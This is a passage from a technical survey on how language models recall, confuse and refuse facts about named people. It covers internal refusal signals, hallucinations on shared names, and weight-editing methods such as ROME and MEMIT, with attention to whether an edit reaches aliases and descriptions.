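Here $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, $A$ contains tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, and $C$ contains the rest. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model favors answering. For one unanswerable question, $\Delta$ was 3.25, which makes the highest-scoring token in $C$ about 26 times as probable as the highest-scoring token in $A$.

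$\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. This rate ranged from 11% in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues separated the contributions of individual attention heads and MLPs, and traced the preference to a small group of them, a median of 5.2% of each model's components. The components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which often fail to reverse the preference.

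Weakness in the later components can't be the only reason the model answers unanswerable questions, because multiplying their effect by as much as 1,000 barely reduced the number it answered. A small classifier trained on the activations of the whole group made better decisions than $\Delta$ by 12.2 percentage points, so these components contain useful information that is partly lost in the model's final preference.

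Refusals can also have little to do with what a model knows. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The model refused 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all such questions mention a year, which may have been enough to trigger a refusal. The model answered all 153 questions about obscure older facts and got two-thirds of them wrong. For instance, it confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars.

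Kazei also tested whether the hidden state before the first word of an answer predicts a refusal better than the wording of the question does. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe of that state was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier based on the question alone. The gain was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 points in Llama 3.2 3B, too small to distinguish from noise. Without this comparison, a probe that only detects the year in a question would seem to detect the model's uncertainty.

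Pushing the hidden state towards refusal made Qwen3-1.7B begin every reply like a refusal, but only about a third of the replies went on to decline. The rest answered the question. Kazei got the same proportion by forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its hidden state. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. In this model, the direction seems to control how a reply begins and to be separate from the knowledge behind the reply.

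Kazei's result is also a reason for caution about the earlier steering experiments. Ferrando and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they might have counted a reply as a refusal even if it apologized and then gave a birth date.

### False answers that resemble knowledge

A model may invent a fact about Wilson Brown because it has learned none. It may also give a false answer about a familiar person. Texts about Barack Obama often mention Chicago, where he began his political career, and a model might use that association to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu".

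Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model's internal states look much the same for such an error as for a correct answer. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual statements, blocked attention from the subject's name, and measured how much the predictions changed using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They called a wrong answer an *associated hallucination* if blocking the name changed the predictions by more than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

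The error is easy to make. In one of their own examples, they list "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct statement, but Obama taught law in Chicago and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The proportions depended strongly on the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

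| Popularity of subject | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of the scale | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest third of the scale | 52% | 14% | 34% |

For the most popular subjects, associated hallucinations made up nearly three in ten errors. The model also processed associated and unassociated hallucinations differently. For associated hallucinations, as for correct answers, changing the subject's hidden states had a large effect on the prediction, and much information passed from the name to the final token. Both the effect and the information flow were weaker for unassociated hallucinations.

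Cheang and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Information given to the classifier | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
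| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Unassociated hallucinations are easy to detect, but the best classifier for associated ones is only moderately better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

Part of this similarity comes from how Cheang and colleagues defined associated hallucinations. They chose wrong answers that depended on the subject's name as much as a typical correct answer does, so it isn't surprising that attention looks similar for both kinds of answer. They acknowledge this and point out that their tests on hidden states provide separate evidence. Their definition also doesn't separate an association with a person from an association with a name. A model that knows nothing about a man with a Polish surname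 might guess that he was born in Warsaw, and blocking his name would change that guess too.

The distinction matters for attempts to train models to decline to answer. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, replacing each answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same rate as for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

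After training on associated hallucinations, the model refused only 33% of new questions that had led to such hallucinations and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones. This is likely because the hidden states of associated hallucinations have no common pattern. Each state reflects what the model associates with a particular subject, whereas the states for subjects it knows little about tend to be similar.

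These findings show that familiarity latents have limits, but they don't contradict Ferrando and colleagues. A latent for known entities can correctly activate on "Barack Obama" whether the question is about his wife or a minor detail of his schooldays. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents in a chat model that distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The best one in Gemma 2B was active in texts about unknown or undisclosed things and reached an AUROC of 0.73. It is useful as a warning sign but would miss many errors.

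### Several people under one name

Refusal training is unlikely to help much when a model has reliable facts but attaches them to the wrong person. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of two men named Dick Hanley. One was a swimmer born in 1936, and the other, known from American football, died in 1970. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote a biography of a single Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970.

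Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entities on average. For each name, they retrieved five Wikipedia passages and asked a model to write a biography based only on those passages, with citations. The page titles often identified the person, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". The prompt contained the facts, and the model had to match them to the right people, which is a form of the binding problem. Retrieval by name, one of the mechanisms Gur-Arieh and colleagues identified, can't by itself separate two people named Dick Hanley.

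The usual way of checking such biographies misses the error. A measure called FActScore divides a text into short factual claims and checks each of them against Wikipedia. If $A$ is the set of claims, the score is

$$\mathrm{FS} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} [a \text{ is supported by Wikipedia}],$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. "Dick Hanley was born in 1936" has support on one page and "Dick Hanley died in 1970" on another, so the false biography gets full marks. Citations don't solve this, because each sentence can cite a page that really does support it.

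Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia entity $e_i$ that best matches each group $A_i$, and checks the whole group against that entity's page:

$$\mathrm{D\text{-}FS} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_i \sum_{a \in A_i} [a \text{ is supported by the page of } e_i].$$

Suppose a biography contains ten claims, six true only of the swimmer and four true only of the other man. FActScore gives it 10/10. D-FActScore also gives it 10/10 if the text clearly describes two men, but 6/10 if the text presents them as one man, because the swimmer's page supports only six claims.

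Human annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models. All three models date from 2023, and the ChatGPT version tested ran on GPT-3.5, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would identify | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
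| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama's biographies contained facts about 1.7 people on average but read as if they were about one person. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied accurately from the passages, but lower on D-FActScore because it was worse at separating people with the same name. ChatGPT's output usually indicated that several people had the same name.

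When Chiang and Lee automated the scoring and applied it to all 500 names, Llama-2-70b-chat scored only slightly higher on D-FActScore than the 13-billion-parameter version, 86.4% compared with 86.0%. The automated scores tend to be too high (human annotators had given the smaller model 78.4% on its 100 biographies), so they are better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often any of them merges people.

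When a model wrote about just one of several people who shared a name, it chose the one with the most Wikipedia page views only 45% to 55% of the time.

Without retrieved passages, a model has to rely on memory to tell namesakes apart. Sakata and colleagues found that hidden states for ambiguous names separate well when the sentence shows who is meant, but "Tell me a bio of Dick Hanley" doesn't show that. Training may also have led the model to confuse people whose names overlap, as Wang and Sun's account of interference would predict. Chiang and Lee's experiment doesn't show how often either problem occurs, because the model got the facts from the prompt.

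The two routes to a false attribute could also combine. Suppose someone asks about a local electrician called Michael Jordan. The familiar name may suppress a refusal, and the facts most strongly associated with it belong to the basketball player. The model might then attribute the player's career in Chicago to the electrician.

### Complaints from the people described

People have complained about false biographical claims, but it is seldom clear from the complaints why a model made them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* that a reader sent him a text in 2023 with the claim that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta. He has no chicken and no pet of that name. He also reports that the actor Harry Shearer sent him a faulty AI-written biography of Shearer.

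Marcus is a public figure, so his name could have suppressed a refusal in a model that works like Claude 3.5 Haiku. This would explain why the model answered, but not why it came up with a chicken. The name "Henrietta" might come from a text about someone else called Gary or Marcus, which would make it a merged fact. Or the model might have given anyone's hen that name because it is plausible, in which case neither familiarity nor a namesake supplied the detail. A leading question could also have introduced the chicken.

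Shearer's biography could likewise contain facts about another person, or roles the model associated with him because he worked with the actors who played them. Comparing each error with the biographies of his namesakes and colleagues would suggest where it came from, but several sources might fit the same error.

Researchers with access to the model that wrote about Henrietta could apply Cheang and colleagues' test by blocking attention from Marcus's name and checking whether "Henrietta" became less likely. If it stayed just as likely, the model had probably not drawn the name from anything it associated with him. If it became much less likely, they would still have to find out whether the model associated the name with Marcus himself or with someone who shares part of his name.

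## An edited fact asked for under another name

If a model's output wrongly attributes a pet to someone, a developer can correct that one fact with knowledge editing, which usually changes some of the model's weights. The developer specifies the correction under one name, such as "Prince", but users may ask about "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder of Paisley Park Records".

### How ROME rewrites a fact

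*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which several later methods extend. ROME treats an MLP in one middle layer as a store of facts. If the activations of the MLP's neurons form a list $k$ and their output vectors are the columns of a matrix $W$, the MLP's output is $Wk$. Meng and colleagues call $k$ the *key* and $Wk$ the *value*.

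An edit that gives Prince a new sibling takes three steps.

1. To find the key $k_*$, run the model on texts that end in "Prince" and record the activations at the last token of the name. Averaging over 50 short random openings makes the key depend less on the words before the name.
2. To find the value $v_*$, search for an output vector that makes the model complete "The sibling of Prince is" with the new name. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Prince is a", so that he remains a musician.
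3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how active the neurons usually are and which ones tend to be active together. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to activity that is common across many texts. The added matrix has rank one, so it adds the same vector to every output, scaled by an amount that depends on the key.

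Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit 10,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The edited model scored 99.8% on the edited statements, up from 22.2%. ROME's key represents only the subject, and the value holds both the relation and the new object, so several edits to one person can conflict.

### How much of the edit reaches an alias

The formula also gives the effect on any other name. Suppose that "Prince Roger Nelson" produces the key $k'$ at "Nelson". Multiplying the edited matrix by $k'$ gives

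$$\hat{W}k' = Wk' + s\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

After the edit, the output for the alias is its old output plus a share $s$ of the change made for "Prince". The share is 1 if the two keys are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal under the weighting by $C^{-1}$.

Take an invented layer with two neurons, where the first is usually more active than the second:

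$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = (2,\ 2), \qquad C^{-1}k_* = (0.5,\ 2).$$

| Name | Key | Product with $C^{-1}k_*$ | Share of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prince" | (2, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 100% |
| Close alias | (2, 1.5) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 80% |
| Distant alias | (2, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 20% |

The distant alias activates the first neuron exactly as much as "Prince" does. Without $C^{-1}$, the alias's share would be 4/8, or 50%. But many other names also activate that neuron, so $C^{-1}$ gives the match little weight.

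A partial share can be enough to change the answer. Suppose the unedited model scores "Tyka" 4 points above "Nicholas" under all three names, and the full edit moves the difference 10 points towards "Nicholas". If the effect is proportional to the share, the difference moves 8 points under the close alias, which puts "Nicholas" ahead by 4. Under the distant alias it moves only 2 points, so "Tyka" stays ahead by 2. The model would give the new answer for any alias with a share above 40%, so a perfect score on aliases does not mean that they receive the whole edit.

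The numbers in this derivation are invented. In a real model, later layers could amplify or weaken the change, and the alias may have a different output to begin with. The formula also doesn't account for whom a name refers to, so an unrelated person whose key was (2, 1.5) would also receive 80% of the change that gives Prince a new sibling. An editing method therefore has to apply the edit to names with fairly similar keys when they belong to the same person, but not otherwise.

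### Prince Roger Nelson and the founder of Paisley Park Records

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, created a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. In their main example, the edit gives Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Two of their six tests ask for the edited fact without using the name "Prince" alone:

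- The alias test asks for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson.
- The description test asks for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records.

Other tests check that Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling and that his mother hasn't changed.

The aliases and related facts come from Wikidata. The 1,000 edits to popular entities have an average of 4.7 alias questions and 3.9 description questions per edit. The 1,000 randomly chosen facts, mostly about obscure entities, have an average of only 1.3 alias questions per edit.

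Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked under the original name, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. A model that had never learned who founded Paisley Park Records would therefore not count as failing the description test. But a model might still have reached its old answer by linking the label directly to Tyka, without identifying the founder, if texts about the label often mention her.

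Alias accuracy was at least 86.8% for every combination of model, method and set of edits. Accuracy on descriptions was much lower. Across the three sets of edits on GPT-2 XL, it averaged 37.7% for ROME and 39.1% for MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts and several layers. For popular entities alone, MEMIT scored 100% on aliases and 21.2% on descriptions.

Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Cohen and colleagues began each question with a sentence of the form "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince", without changing the weights. A 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model then scored 100% on aliases and 65.6% on descriptions for popular entities. The model still had to identify the founder from its weights, but the prompt gave the new sibling's name.

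### One hundred edits with newer methods

In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) tested three weight-editing methods on 100 of the popular edits. AlphaEdit restricts the weight change to directions in which the keys for existing knowledge have almost no component. SUIT, their own method, also removes the part of the subject's key that many entities share.

| Method | Aliases | Descriptions | Other correct answers kept | Other relations unchanged |
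|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.597 |
| SUIT | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| MEMIT | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.074 | 0.220 |

The third column of scores covers facts such as Tyka still being Prince's sibling, and the fourth covers facts such as who his mother is.

Park and colleagues report scores of 1.000 and 0.000, but not how many questions each score is based on or which model they edited. At the benchmark's average rates, 100 popular edits would come with about 470 alias questions and 390 description questions before filtering. If a model failed all of 390 independent questions, a true success rate above about 1% would be unlikely. If filtering left only 20 questions and the model failed them all, a rate as high as 14% would still be plausible. Questions about the same edit are also not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent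 questions would.

MEMIT's 0.131 is weak evidence about aliases because the edited model also lost nearly all the other correct answers it should have kept, which suggests that the edits damaged it more generally. In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model gave the new answer for 76.2% of the facts when they applied the edits in batches of 100, but for none when they applied them one or ten at a time. Accumulated changes could have caused similar damage in the alias test. Park and colleagues describe the alias test as using single edits, but do not say whether they restored the original weights after each one.

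AlphaEdit's perfect alias score is compatible with the earlier derivation. For a first, single edit, its formula gives an alias the same kind of share relative to the original name, with AlphaEdit's projection matrix $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$:

$$s = \frac{k_*^{\top}Pk'}{k_*^{\top}Pk_*}.$$

Removing the shared part of a key should reduce the change for unrelated people without greatly affecting a true alias. SUIT's results on other subjects are also consistent with this. After SUIT made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, the model still correctly answered 74.2% of questions about facts it should have kept, compared with 31.0% for AlphaEdit. SUIT also changes how the new value is computed, but removing the shared part of the key alone raised the figure to 74.7%.

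### Weight changes and late steering

Aliases are sometimes harder. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) compared six editing methods on 120 popular edits from RippleEdits, using two old models, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B. IKE puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt. SAKE and MEGA steer the model's hidden states without changing its weights.

| Method | GPT-2 XL: original name | Aliases | Descriptions | Llama-2 7B: original name | Aliases | Descriptions |
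|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 25% | 0% | 48% | 24% | 2% |
| ROME | 96% | 53% | 0% | 99% | 73% | 4% |
| MEMIT | 55% | 22% | 0% | 98% | 79% | 3% |
| IKE | 96% | 1% | 0% | 93% | 5% | 0% |
| SAKE | 45% | 70% | 35% | 47% | 63% | 24% |
| MEGA | 80% | 64% | 45% | 82% | 64% | 25% |

ROME's alias scores are well below the minimum of 86.8% in the 2023 test. Failed edits explain little of this, because ROME's edits almost always worked under the original name. MEMIT's 22% on GPT-2 XL is less informative, since the edit failed nearly half the time. On Llama-2 7B, where the edit almost always worked, MEMIT's edits carried over to 79% of aliases. This is further reason to doubt that MEMIT's score of 0.131 in the test by Park and colleagues reflects a special weakness with aliases.

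The two studies also report different results for descriptions. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL scored 21.2% on popular entities in the 2023 study and 0% in the later one, although the benchmark, model and method are nominally the same. Differences in how the studies selected edits and scored answers could explain the gap. Cohen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens, and they removed questions that the unedited model got wrong. In the later study, only 73 of the 120 edits have description questions.

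The results for prompting conflict even more sharply. IKE almost never got a model to apply the new fact to an alias, whereas the simpler "Imagine that" prompt did so reliably. Putting a fact in the prompt evidently does not guarantee that a model will apply it under every name. The examples in IKE's prompts may lead the model to apply the fact only to questions that repeat the original name, but Cao and colleagues did not test this.

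Descriptions may be so difficult for weight editing because the edits act on early layers. In Llama-2 7B, ROME changed layer 5 and MEMIT changed layers 4 to 8. Sakata and colleagues found that different names for one entity already cluster well in that model by about layer 5, so their keys may be similar enough for an edit to reach them. The person behind a description became readable later, around layer 8 on average, in Biran and colleagues' test of Llama-2 13B. At the edited layer, the hidden state at "Records" may still represent little more than a record company, so it would not produce Prince's key. The model would then identify Prince only after passing the layer that contains his new sibling.

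The steering methods act in later layers. MEGA altered layers 13 to 31 of Llama-2 7B, and SAKE altered only the last layer. By then the model may already represent the person a description refers to, which fits the methods' higher scores. But both also use a separate detector to identify prompts that concern the edited fact. Some of their success may come from the detector matching the description, rather than from the model connecting it to Prince. Oddly, SAKE also did better on aliases than on the original name, so the questions may not be equally difficult across columns.

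### Questions that change more than the name

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *UNIEDIT*, a much larger benchmark from Wikidata with 311,000 edits in 25 fields from biology to literature. Its questions can use an alias for the subject or the object, reverse the relation, require additional facts, or combine several of these. The table gives results for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Method | Edited fact | Related questions |
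|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7% | 51.8% |
| ROME | 75.8% | 51.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1% | 55.1% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 51.9% |
| SERAC | 99.0% | 83.7% |
| IKE | 93.5% | 89.5% |

The unedited model, in the first row, scored slightly higher than ROME's 51.4%, so that figure doesn't show partial success. On GPT-J, ROME raised the score on related questions from 33.0% to 45.3%, so its edits spread to some extent in that model. These averages combine many kinds of question, so they can't show how often an edit carried over to questions that differed only in using an alias. Chen and colleagues do report that most methods did worse when a question combined an alias with a reversed relation and further facts.

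GRACE and SERAC store edits in a separate component and use them when a question seems relevant. GRACE applies an edit only when the model's internal state is close enough to a stored one. It reproduced almost every edited fact but did no better than the unedited model on related questions. SERAC, which trains its components on examples of edits, did much better on them. IKE also did well on them, although it failed on aliases in Cao and colleagues' test, so its performance must depend heavily on the examples in the prompt and the kind of question. Storing a fact outside the weights does not solve the problem of recognizing it under another name, because the system still has to match the question to the stored fact.

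### Updating a fact in an outside memory

Some AI systems store statements from earlier text in a searchable memory and add the relevant ones to the prompt. If the memory contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and the system then receives "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", it should replace the first statement. It can do so only if it detects that both statements are about the same cyclist's team.

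*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests how often retrieval finds the current fact when the update uses a shorter name. It uses 892 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, with 468 reserved for the final test. In the hardest version, the first statement about each person or organisation gives the full name and all later ones use a short form, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard or "Los Angeles" for the Los Angeles Rams. The questions always use the full name. The table shows how often the first statement retrieved was the current one.

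| How the memory matches names | Updates use full names | Updates use short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity of whole statements | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Approximate spelling, for updates | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Approximate spelling, for updates and questions | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| List of aliases, for updates | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| List of aliases, for updates and questions | 99.4% | 91.2% |
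| Perfect matching of updates | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Exact matching looks almost perfect when the name stays the same. When an update shortens "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard", exact matching stores his latest position under a new person, so the memory contains two records for one man. Even perfect matching of updates loses 15 points, because a search for "Marcelo Ebrard" can miss a correctly filed statement that says only "Ebrard". It therefore helps to match names in the question as well as in the update.

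An outdated statement can cause wrong answers even when the memory retrieves the current one first. In the version with full names, Murshed compared two memories that returned the same first statement as each other for each of the 468 questions. One had deleted the outdated statements, and the other still returned them lower in the results. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 98.3% of questions correctly with the first memory and 32.7% with the second. Adding the year to each statement removed the difference. A system that fails to recognise an alias may therefore still answer correctly if it keeps reliable dates and retrieves both the old and the current statement.

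Existing memory systems also did worse with short forms. In a smaller test with 150 facts, the same Qwen model's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 60.0% with LangMem and from 59.3% to 43.3% with Graphiti. With ERASE, a published method that Murshed reimplemented, and a stronger model managing the memory, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 81.3%. ERASE finds the five stored statements most similar to an update and has a model decide whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. If the update uses only "Ebrard", the old statement about Marcelo Ebrard may not be among the five, in which case the model can't correct it.

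Looser matching can cause the opposite error, merging two entities. When a smaller model managed ERASE's memory, it sometimes deleted facts about people or organisations that the update had not mentioned. The memory returned no version of 13.3% of the facts. Overwriting makes such a mistake permanent, whereas a system that marks old statements as invalid can restore them.

Most of these short forms share a word with the full name, which makes them easier than many real aliases. With real nicknames and misspellings, a list of aliases did two to three points better than approximate spelling matching, even when the matching also covered the questions. Murshed did not test pronouns or descriptions. If an update said that "the founder of Paisley Park Records" had a new sibling, a list of Prince's names would not be enough to file the update correctly. The memory would also need the fact that he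 founded the label.

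## Editing several facts about one person

RippleEdits changes one fact about a person at a time, but real updates often change several at once. A footballer who moves abroad has a new club, a new city and a new coach. A developer who corrects a false biography may have to change a birthplace, a profession and a spouse.

### MEMIT as a least-squares fit

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT so that engineers could write thousands of facts into a model in one operation. In each layer it edits, MEMIT looks for the weight matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new facts:

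$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \Big( \sum_{\text{old } i} \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{\text{new } j} \lVert W k_j - v_j \rVert^2 \Big).$$

The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W_0 + R K^{\top} (C + K K^{\top})^{-1},$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix. The columns of $K$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the gaps between the new values and the layer's current outputs. The old keys enter only through $C$, the same kind of summary that ROME uses. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME forces its one new key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts some error so that it can fit many facts at once. MEMIT also divides the change among several layers, six of them in GPT-J.

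*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as the representative method of its kind. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with facts from CounterFact, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one 98.9% of the time. But this test rarely required two changes to one subject, because CounterFact has only 1.1 facts per subject on average, according to *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025). Meng and colleagues excluded only direct contradictions from the edits, such as two different sports for Michael Jordan.

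### One key, two values

Suppose that a batch contains the edits "John Smith now plays basketball" and "John Smith comes from England". Like ROME, MEMIT takes the key at "Smith", where the model has processed the same two words in both sentences and has not yet reached the relation. Both edits therefore have the same key $k$, but they have different values $v_1$ and $v_2$. Their combined error is

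$$\lVert Wk - v_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert Wk - v_2 \rVert^2 = 2\,\Big\lVert Wk - \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2} \Big\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2.$$

No choice of $W$ can reduce the last term. At best, the layer can output the average of the two values, but the need to preserve old facts keeps it from fully reaching that average.

In an invented example, a layer has two outputs, one that moves the model towards "basketball" and one that moves it towards "England". Each new answer needs a push of at least 6 to overtake the old one.

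| Edit | Push towards "basketball" | Push towards "England" | New answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport only | 10 | 0 | Sport |
| Country only | 0 | 10 | Country |
| Both, with separate values | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Both, with one shared value | 8 | 8 | Both |

With ten facts and ten separate values, each fact would get a push of only 1. The last row shows that a single vector can carry both facts, but the edit fails because MEMIT computes their values independently and then averages them. Spreading the change over several layers doesn't help, because the two sentences give identical keys in every layer.

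### One hundred facts about John Smith

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured the damage with two sets of edits that differ only in their subjects. They chose 100 relations that Wikidata uses for people, such as father and doctoral advisor, and took one fact for each relation from real entries. In the distinct-subject set, they assigned each fact to a different person, as in "Paul Morand's doctoral advisor is Dennis W. Sciama". In the same-subject set, they assigned all 100 facts to John Smith.

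MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply at two edits when John Smith was the subject of every edit, and it fell below 50% by ten. The rate hardly changed when each edit had a different subject. The table shows the rates for batches of 100.

| Model | MEMIT, 100 people | MEMIT, John Smith | MEMIT-Merge, John Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3 8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |
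| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |

Dong and colleagues give no score for the unedited models, so some of MEMIT's 27% to 38% may not come from the edits.

They also varied the sentence pattern to test whether the keys were responsible. In "The name of the doctoral advisor of John Smith is", the relation comes before the name, so it can affect the hidden state at "Smith". In Meng and colleagues' formula, the key comes only from random openings and the name, so it would be the same in any sentence, but Dong and colleagues describe a key that also depends on the words before the name. The table gives the average distance between two keys in a batch for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

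| Sentence pattern | John Smith | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| "[Name]'s [relation] is" | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| "The name of the [relation] of [name] is" | 10.5 | 26.2 |

Putting the relation first moves John Smith's keys apart, but only to about 40% of the distance between different people's keys. When Dong and colleagues edited batches with average distances between keys of about 0, 10 and 25, edits succeeded less often the closer the keys were. The comparison between 0 and 10 is the most useful because only the wording changes, not the name or the facts.

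MEMIT-Merge replaces the separate values with a single one. For each subject, it searches for the vector that makes all the new answers likely together:

$$v = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{j} -\log P_v(o_j \mid s, r_j),$$

where $s$ is the subject, $r_j$ and $o_j$ are the relation and new object of edit $j$, and $P_v$ is the model's prediction when the layer outputs $v$. This is the shared value in the invented example. It made no difference for distinct subjects, as one would expect, and it recovered between a third and just over half of the loss for John Smith. Dong and colleagues' summary says that MEMIT-Merge stays above 90% when MEMIT drops to about 50%, but that can only describe much smaller batches than those in the table. For reworded sentences, MEMIT-Merge succeeded 32% to 44% of the time with John Smith, compared with 77% to 91% with 100 people.

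### Edits made one after another

Duan and colleagues built a benchmark, S²RKE, for cases where a developer doesn't know all the changes in advance. It covers 4,503 subjects, with an average of 4.9 facts about each. They compared six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each edit concerned a different one. The other three methods showed little difference, but they were less effective to begin with.

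Duan and colleagues isolated the effect of order by making a series of edits in which the first and last concerned either the same subject or different ones. The first edit survived much less well when the last one had the same subject. In a separate test with two edits, the keys for edits that shared a subject had a cosine similarity close to 1 (the value for vectors that point in the same direction), and the first edit often failed.

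In the invented example, the layer would output (10, 0) after the edit to John Smith's sport. A later edit to his country could change the output to (10, 10) and keep both facts, since MEMIT searches for each new value by adding a correction to the model's current state. But it searches for a vector that produces "England" without checking that the model still answers "basketball" when asked about his sport.

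### Merged values are fragile

Editing all the facts together avoids this problem but creates another. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found that models edited with MEMIT-Merge often repeat a new fact in the sentence form used for the edit but fail to recall it when a user asks for it in a question or instruction.

They measured how much random noise they could add to a value in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before the model gave the new answer less than 90% of the time. The average limit was 92.9 for a single fact and 23.3 for a merged value, so a vector that has to satisfy several relations evidently tolerates less noise. Asking in a different form shifted the layer's output by 26.1 on average, just over the limit for merged values. The shift and the limit are not strictly comparable, because the noise points in random directions, while a change of wording can only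 shift the edit's contribution along directions that the edit added.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the shift to $C$. The name's key barely changes with the form of the question (cosine similarity 0.88 to 0.92), but multiplying by an inverse of $C$ magnifies small differences in unusual directions. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the shift to 17.4. Their method, RoSE, makes this replacement and searches for the merged value with several phrasings of each fact. On instructions built from S²RKE, Qwen gave the new answer 86.7% of the time with RoSE, 75.5% with MEMIT-Merge and 50.5% with MEMIT. Without any edit, it scored 26.0%.

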